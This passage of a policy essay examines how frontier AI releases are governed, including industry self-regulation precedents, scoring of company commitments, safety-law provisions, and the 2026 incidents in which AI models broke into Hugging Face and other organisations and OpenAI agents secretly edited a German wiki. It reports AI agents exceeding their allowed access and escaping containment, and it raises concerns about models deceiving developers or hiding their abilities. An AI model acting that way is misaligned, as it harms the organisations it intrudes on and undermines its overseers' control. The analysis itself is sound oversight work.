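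A developer that cannot talk to its rivals can still correct for the problem by demanding better evidence before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad initiatives are equally likely, each of two decision-makers should act only if it estimates the initiative's value to be at least 0.54. With four decision-makers, the threshold rises to 1. Companies could also share test results, which would carry less antitrust risk than voting jointly on release dates. Both measures depend on companies caring more about avoiding a harmful release than about being first.

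Competition can weaken even that motive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If a disaster would reduce every competitor's payoff by the same amount D, whoever caused it, a company gets G₁ − D for going first and G₂ − D for going second. The difference is G₁ − G₂, so D doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. In this model, a company that trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's also has more reason to hurry as its fear of disaster grows. Anthropic's argument for staying in the lead has the same structure.

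The result applies less neatly to software flaws. If defenders patch while the first company waits, a rival's later release does less damage, so D differs between the two cases. One company's restraint therefore has some value, though it may not last long.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher then at Oxford, accepts the argument but thinks it seldom matters in practice. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. He thinks she should pass it on to the next stage of development, because many later stages exist to catch such problems. He makes an exception for rare disasters, new technologies and areas with little regulation, and expected future AI to involve all three. A hosted model has some later stages, since its developer can tighten the filters or shut it down, but an open-weight model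 has none.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history is full of people who did good by defying everyone else, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour such people, but suggest that we remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often too deferential, so more defiance helped. A developer with a finished product is in a very different position from Ellsberg, who risked prison, because its investors and customers usually want the release to go ahead.

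A more serious difficulty is that the same mathematics applies to vetoes. If five agencies could each block a release, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, they would stop 41% of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The argument therefore supports making one well-informed decision rather than giving many officials a veto.

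The case against relying on companies supports public control only where that control applies. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if each country follows its own law, the problem reappears between countries, and the most permissive one decides. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise observe that each company or government can slow itself but not the others. Dangerous capabilities also spread through published research, open weights and distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to submit safety cases to outside review, but admits that these cannot stop capabilities from spreading by routes that bypass developers. A law that bound only the most careful companies would do little for the people who run critical infrastructure.

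### A company can rewrite its own rules

Google revised its safety framework between two model releases in 2025. Watchorn and Frederiksen of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, compared the versions. Under the February version, a model reached the cyber threshold if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to cut their cost to a tenth or less. Under the September version, it had to help enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google also introduced harder hacking challenges. Earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 older challenges. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, solved 11 of them but none of the 13 new ones.

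Watchorn and Frederiksen think Gemini 3 Pro may have crossed the February threshold, although it did not cross the September one. They object that outsiders cannot tell whether a model has become safer or the company has reclassified it, which would be a problem even if Google acted in good faith.

Google had a good reason to write harder challenges, since its model had nearly exhausted the old ones. Solving 11 of 12 puzzles also does not prove that a model makes attacks ten times cheaper, and the critics could compare the results only because Google published both. The new definition is harder to defend than the new test because outsiders would have more trouble checking it. They could check whether a model reduces the cost of an attack by running the attack with and without it. To estimate the added harm, they would also have to predict who would use the model and what those users would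 attack, and Google knows more about its users than outsiders do.

Ambiguous wording can have the same effect as a rewrite. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High for cyber capability and allegedly released without some safeguards that critics thought OpenAI's framework required. If a company writes and interprets a rule, its own reading prevails in any dispute over what the rule means. The clauses that let companies relax safeguards in response to rivals raise the same problem.

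Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a more general test from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Someone is accountable if outsiders can see what they did, an independent body can make them justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost finds that voluntary commitments by AI companies meet none of these conditions. That finding is now too harsh on the first condition, because several outside organisations test models before release, and Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026) that includes third-party audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

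An audit can catch a company that breaks its rule, but it is much less useful when the company amends the rule first and then follows the new version. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it, and observe that today's evaluators have only the ability to check.

A company could remedy much of this problem with modest steps: giving notice before it changes a threshold, running the old and new tests side by side for at least one release, and letting an outside evaluator publish both results. It would still make the final decision. The lack of checks on company rules is therefore a strong argument for outside verification but a weak one for taking the decision away from companies.

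### A say for the people at risk

Just Security also objects to depending on a company even when it chooses well, arguing that democratic societies "should not have to depend on the moral restraint of corporate leaders" when hospitals, power grids and elections are at stake. This objection concerns legitimacy, or whether the company has the right to decide for everyone, so evidence of good results cannot fully answer it.

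Suppose a company never releases a model that does more harm than good, never holds one back longer than necessary, and all other developers follow its lead. Its share of the costs, its rivals' mistakes and the wording of its framework would no longer matter. Suppose also that everybody knows the company is infallible, so nobody has to worry about future mistakes. Would a hospital that depends on its decisions still have reason to complain?

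In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere in their life, even if the power is never used. His best-known example is a slave whose master is kind. The slave may live comfortably, but only for as long as the master chooses. Rost applies this idea to AI companies by asking whether the people affected by a release can challenge, review and override the decision. They cannot, so he rates voluntary commitments as "failing" on this measure and on legitimacy.

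One objection to Pettit's argument is that it covers too many cases. The maintainers of wolfSSL could put a dangerous flaw into billions of devices, and any carmaker could hurt strangers. Few people would say that all of them dominate us. But the public has some control over carmakers, through safety regulators before a car goes on sale and through the courts afterwards. People harmed by the release of a frontier model may be able to sue later, but they have almost no way to object beforehand. This difference is one of degree, and it matters most when the harm would be too large to compensate. The maintainers of shared software are a harder case because the public has little control over them either, so anyone who accepts Pettit's argument should probably worry about them too.

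A second objection is that if the company is always right, an outside body can only make things worse, because every decision it changes was correct. If it wrongly delays one good release in twenty, defenders get some tools late, and attackers may exploit flaws that those tools would have found. Someone who thinks only results matter will reject outside review for this reason, but supporters of the legitimacy claim have to accept the harm and should say so openly.

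Joseph Raz's theory ties authority to good results, but even he made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as choosing a spouse. That exception is harder to apply to the question of whether a model can escape a browser's sandbox, and hospital patients would lose little by leaving that question to an infallible company.

Developers have no special expertise in deciding how much risk is acceptable. That decision is harder to hand over to a company because it is unclear what it would mean for the company to be "correct". If the right answer is what patients would accept after hearing the evidence, the company has to find out what they think, which already gives them a limited say. If it is whatever the company considers a fair balance, the example assumes that the company's values should prevail, which is the point in dispute.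 The legitimacy claim is therefore strong for the acceptable level of risk but weak for technical findings about a model.

A binding vote among the leading developers would greatly reduce the danger from a single permissive company, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it may leave out millions of people whom the decision affects. The vote also excludes anyone who could have built the technology but chose not to because they thought it too dangerous, which tilts the result towards release. The standards meetings under the White House accord have the same weakness, since only the signatories are promised a place.

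Government control does not automatically pass the test. Rost compared six arrangements, including the European Union's AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute, and rated none of them better than "adequate" on either legitimacy or freedom from domination. Rost rated the British institute "strained" on both, partly because ministers had created it without legislation. These are one person's ratings of six very different cases, and Rost presents them as hypotheses. Still, an official who blocks a release without giving reasons has the same kind of uncontrolled power as a chief executive who approves one. A British hospital would also have no vote in an American agency's decisions, even if it runs the same browser as an American hospital. Just Security calls for democracies to act together and proposes a public power to pause releases, but it does not explain how people in one country could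 contest another's decision.

A legitimate process would at least require published reasons, a hearing for objections from outside the industry, and an independent body with the power to overturn the decision. An urgent decision to withhold a model could take effect immediately, with the hearing afterwards. For an open-weight release, the hearing would have to come first because a later ruling could not recall the model.

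## How well self-regulation has worked

Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and electric utilities all tried self-regulation before AI companies did, and in each of these industries one firm's failure can hurt people who have never dealt with it. Their results differ enough to suggest what makes self-regulation work. The AI record is only about three years long, but it includes promises that outsiders have scored, an alleged breach of a safety framework, and several accidents that a company could have kept quiet.

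### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Other nuclear utilities realised that one more accident at any plant could end the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a reactor joined. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the utilities' dependence on one another's safety.

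INPO sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years, including staff on loan from other utilities. The team grades the plant, and chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting. An insurer jointly owned by the utilities considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO keeps the grades from the public, so plant staff can be frank with inspectors, but outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors were too lenient.

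The average American reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, and less than twice a year by the early 1990s. Rees thought INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

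INPO's power had limits. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did little until the NRC learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered a shutdown in 1987. INPO then told the company bluntly that its management had failed, and the top executives soon left. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and add that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant.

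Even the two bodies together missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Nuclear technology does not by itself make operators careful, either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, where companies and officials followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

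### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies had a similar motive. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main US trade association launched Responsible Care and required its members to take part.

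The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the form, but nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

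King and Lenox tested whether this worked by comparing members with non-members. They used emissions reports that federal law requires from chemical plants above a certain size, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in the sample in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in that year, and calculated

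relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. King and Lenox combined each company's plant scores into a single score and measured how it changed from year to year, allowing for differences such as the company's size and how well known it was.

The companies that joined were, on average, dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after the programme began they cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that relied on changes within each company over time. Few companies joined or left during those years, so the stricter method had little data to draw on. Overall, the data show no sign that the programme made members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed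 them down.

Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. The fall in members' emissions, which the association could truthfully have cited, is therefore weak evidence that the programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it.

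They acknowledge that members may look dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also provides little evidence about accidents, which were too rare to measure. But the pattern fits what economists expect from a club that cannot punish its members. Poor performers have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like everyone else (adverse selection), and once they join they can skip the work (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, in which each company is tempted to leave the effort to others because the whole industry bears the harm when self-regulation fails.

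The association later required members to get certification from outside auditors. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, this research directly helped improve the programme.

### Electricity before and after the 2003 blackout

After a large blackout in 1965, American utilities wrote voluntary rules for keeping the power grid stable. The body that managed these rules is now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Utilities had an obvious reason to follow them, because their networks are connected and one company's mistake can black out its neighbours within minutes.

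On 14 August 2003, power lines owned by the Ohio utility FirstEnergy sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. A software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. The failure spread through eight states and Ontario and cut off power to about 50 million people. A joint American and Canadian investigation found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties for violations.

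NERC itself had been asking Congress for enforceable rules since the late 1990s. Wholesale electricity markets had opened to competition in that decade, and utilities that used to help one another became rivals, which made costly voluntary rules harder to sustain. Congress authorized enforceable rules in 2005. NERC still drafts the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve them, send them back, or order NERC to address a problem it has neglected. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Florida Power & Light later paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

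The American grid has not had a cascading failure on the scale of 2003 since, but such failures are so rare that this proves little. Cold weather is a better comparison because it involves the same industry body, NERC. After freezing temperatures knocked out power plants in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended better winter protection, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. Many plants failed again in the far worse freeze of February 2021, when more than four million homes and businesses lost power and over 200 people died. NERC's mandatory cold-weather rules came only after the 2021 freeze.

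### What successful programmes had in common

Five conditions differ among these cases and bear directly on AI.

| Condition | Nuclear (INPO) | Chemicals in the 1990s | Grid before 2007 | Grid since 2007 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies, all taking part | Yes | No | Hundreds of companies | Hundreds, all bound by law | Few companies, not all taking part |
| Regular inspection | Yes | No | Limited | Yes | Starting, by invitation |
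| Sanctions | Insurance costs, peer pressure, referral to the NRC | None used | None | Fines | Almost none in the pledges |
| Shared losses | Strong | Mainly reputation | Strong | Strong | Mainly reputation |
| Regulator in reserve | NRC | Not tied to the programme | Weak | FERC | Partial |

The cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of any one condition. The electric grid comes closest to a test, because inspections and sanctions changed in 2007 while the shared losses hardly did. Fear of a common disaster does not seem to be enough by itself, since utilities had every reason to fear one another's failures before 2003 and FirstEnergy still failed to trim the trees near its power lines.

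A simple inequality helps explain why. A company has a financial reason to obey a costly rule if

q × P > C

where q is the chance that somebody proves a breach, P is the total penalty, including lost business, and C is the cost of obeying. Suppose that obeying means a delay that costs a developer $300 million. A $5 million fine could not deter a breach even if detection were certain. If the chance of detection were one in two, the total penalty would have to exceed $600 million. Responsible Care kept both q and P close to zero. INPO raised q with its inspections and P through insurance premiums, embarrassment in front of other executives, and the possibility of a call to the NRC.

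Frontier AI's main advantage for self-regulation is its small number of companies. Perhaps ten matter, compared with more than 50 nuclear utilities when INPO began. But nobody can run an American reactor without a licence, whereas a new AI developer can appear in any country and ignore what the others have agreed. Competition is a bigger difference. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s had a captive regional market, so they lost no sales by helping another utility run its plant safely. King and Lenox list this weaker competition among the likely reasons for INPO's success. AI developers sell to the same customers and may lose them by delaying a release for a few weeks.

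Inspection has improved since September, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded outside evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, these evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. This is closer to INPO's work than earlier outside testing was. The weak point is that each developer chooses its own evaluators and can send them away. Although INPO depended on its members collectively, no single utility could replace it with a more lenient inspector.

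None of the joint pledges provides for fines or expulsion, though California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. An AI developer also owes nothing for a rival's accident and may even gain customers from it. An American nuclear operator, by contrast, has to help pay if the damage from an accident at another operator's reactor exceeds that operator's insurance. At the time of Three Mile Island it could owe at most $5 million per reactor, and Congress raised this limit to $63 million in 1988. Kierans and colleagues point out that the nuclear scheme also caps the industry's total liability, which limits what victims can recover without reducing the harm an accident does.

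The federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so it can act as a kind of backup regulator. But it used export controls, for reasons unrelated to whether Anthropic had kept its safety promises. INPO could strengthen its standards by threatening to call the NRC, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent agency to call. Rost calls voluntary commitments the weakest of the six institutional designs he compares, and observes that they are voluntary because the companies designed them that way. Companies and legislators could therefore change most of these conditions, though probably not the competition.

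### How outsiders score AI companies' promises

King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because federal law required plants to report their emissions. Researchers studying AI developers have mostly had to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. Eight had joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The study split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to look for weaknesses. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence of compliance.

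The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof of compliance, but the company may still have complied. A developer may guard its weights well and say little about how, since details would help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had had only five months to publish anything. The scores therefore measure how well companies documented their compliance, and real compliance could be higher. But a hospital that wants to rely on a company's promise can judge it only by the public evidence.

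The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The large developers at the top might have tested their models and published reports without making any commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies explain what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. That would help, though the experience with Responsible Care's self-assessments is a reason to be cautious about the companies' answers.

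The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader in scope. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The grades follow the American system, in which an A is worth 4 points and an F close to zero.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework grade |
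|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The average grade is 1.27, or about a D+. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's grade has risen, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. The gap between first and last place matters more than the average if the least careful developer largely determines the danger.

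These grades involve considerable judgement. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised. The index also covers matters such as military work and watermarks, which have little to do with releasing a model that can attack software. The safety frameworks column is more relevant, and the same three companies lead it.

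The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. That is a fair description of the written promises, but it predicts behaviour less well, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview six weeks after loosening its policy.

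OpenAI's two results show how much a company's rating depends on the standard used. It had documented 83% of what it promised the White House, and a year and a half later the experts gave it a C. The results cover different periods, but they are compatible because the 2023 commitments never required a company to hold a model back.

### The disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex

The alleged breach that Americans for Responsible Innovation cited dates from February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High for cybersecurity under its framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its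 abilities. The group argued that a High rating required these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said that its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing long tasks alone.

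In one respect OpenAI had been more careful than its rules required. It treated the model as High, although it wrote at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. On autonomy, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test, relied on substitutes, and concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. The framework allowed OpenAI to respond to uncertainty with more protection in the first case and less in the second.

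The public record doesn't show who was right. California's attorney general, who could seek penalties under SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars, far less than the cost of the delay in the example above. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing its clarification before the release, when critics could still have objected.

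A second allegation followed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved appeared to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards before development continues. When OpenAI wrote about that threshold in August, it named a different model, Astra. In both disputes, outsiders had to rely on published documents because only OpenAI could fully test the model.

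### How quickly and fully companies disclosed accidents

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems during internal tests in 2026. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) also took over pages of a public website in Germany. Frameworks and pledges contain few rules on what a company must disclose after such an accident, so how it handles disclosure is good evidence of how open it is when it has a choice.

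| Accident | When the company knew | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | One team saw warning signs in late May; the company made the connection on 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI agents take over pages of a German wiki | Weeks before 4 September, according to two people who spoke to Reuters | After Reuters reported it on 4 September |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | The earliest case was in April; Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |

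OpenAI disclosed its models' connection to the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the warning signs in May should have prompted a faster response. Its disclosure came about eight weeks after those signs.

OpenAI's report of 26 August was unusually detailed, with a dated timeline and a frank list of the company's own failings. It included OpenAI's calculation that a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the report took five weeks to appear, and on 18 August Fortune (2026) still could not name four other affected services.

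OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI set the terms. The researchers had a few days in its offices and could examine roughly one week of events, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. David Krueger, a University of Montreal AI researcher who also sat on the safety index's panel, told Nolan that such groups depend on a developer's goodwill for future access and have to weigh how hard to press. INPO's inspectors did not depend on the goodwill of any one plant in this way.

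The German case reflects much worse on OpenAI. Beginning in May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used site for programmers. Outside researchers discovered the edits in late August. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, and that some staff who wanted a wider investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in that report.

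That explains why the report omitted the wiki, but not why OpenAI published nothing else about it. OpenAI's later statement did not say when it had learned of the edits. It compared them to misbehaviour it had already disclosed and argued, correctly, that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. It also promised to publish its own reporting framework. But two members of Congress had already written to ask whether OpenAI knew of other cases like Hugging Face, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. The European Commission did receive a report on the wiki from OpenAI, though it would not say when.

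Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest evidence in the companies' favour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 past test runs after reading about OpenAI's accident. It found the three break-ins within two days, alerted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public three days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept them secret. It did not name the affected organisations and promised to release only one lightly edited record of what its models had done, citing the need to protect the victims.

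Anthropic had still missed the earliest break-in for about three months, and it checked only after a rival had been embarrassed. That timing is a small example of the "hostages of each other" effect. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. In early September Anthropic disclosed another case of a model hacking outside systems, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

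Nobody can calculate what share of accidents the companies disclose, because undisclosed accidents are not counted. The wiki is known only because two researchers went looking. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Chemical companies, by contrast, had to report their emissions whether or not they joined Responsible Care, which is how outsiders learned that the programme was not working.

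### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI twice stopped part of its most valuable work in 2026, though no law required it to. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial, error and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs and tests continued.

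OpenAI said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This is a continuing expense that a less careful rival can avoid.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that a research model had gained limited internet access. The new safeguards had evidently not solved the containment problem. But the company paused again within weeks of the first pause, which suggests that the August pause was not just for publicity.

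Both pauses count as restraint and were a bigger sacrifice than publishing a framework, but they followed accidents. A commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI welcomed the August pauses and hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of a model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had also paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason both to reassure investors and to hurry.

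Pausing training is also different from withholding a model. OpenAI began releasing Astra between its two pauses, even though its own tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The release mattered sooner to utilities and hospitals than the pauses did, because the pauses affect models that do not yet exist.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a standards organisation, called the August pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". OpenAI's pauses were not predictable, because the company chose when each one began, what it covered and when it ended. They were not easy to verify either, because most of what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI.

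## What existing laws require and allow

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar acts that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. All four laws require companies to disclose information that they used to disclose voluntarily. Only the EU's law lets a public authority take a dangerous model off the market, and none of the four requires approval before release.

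| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
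| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | As in California | As in California, but the framework is due from 2028 | A summary of training data; most safety documents go only to regulators |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York's in an earlier version of the bill | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
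| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Can an authority stop a release? | No | No | No | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. All of these developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model when they release it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

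Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and include a summary of their risk assessments in each release report. They must tell the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The penalties apply only to these larger companies, so a startup that trained a very dangerous model would have to publish the basic facts but would face no fine under the act for failing to do so.

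The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary commitment legally binding, but the company can still change the framework and has up to 30 days afterward to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's policy requires publication by the day the change takes effect.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes xAI's framework as barebones and sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. It is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. The law therefore constrains the developers with the most specific frameworks the most, which gives every developer a reason to be less specific.

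The frameworks have to deal with "catastrophic risk", which the act defines by the size of the harm and by its cause. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things in that incident:

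- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight matters a great deal for digital infrastructure because it largely leaves out attackers who direct a model themselves. These attackers were a large part of the reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Suppose a ransomware gang uses a model to find a zero-day vulnerability in hospital software and build an exploit, then directs an attack that does $3 billion of damage. This attack probably falls outside the definition because the gang supervised it. If the gang had given an AI agent a list of hospitals and left it to work alone, the same damage would probably count.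 Just Security calls the act's threshold reasonable, which is fair only as far as the size of the harm goes.

The threshold is even more restrictive because it applies to a single incident. Forty separate attacks costing $200 million each would do $8 billion of damage without reaching it. It is also unclear how much of a hospital's lost income would count as damage to property.

The duty to report incidents is narrower still. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and took over pages of a German wiki, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The duty also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside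 a test designed to provoke it. California's attorney general could try to apply that clause to the Hugging Face break-in, but would have to show that the model deceived OpenAI as well as attacking Hugging Face.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature originally went much further than California's. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version it passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This prohibition would have applied even if the company's own framework allowed the release.

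The ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text with one close to SB 53. A company now risks a penalty for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework.

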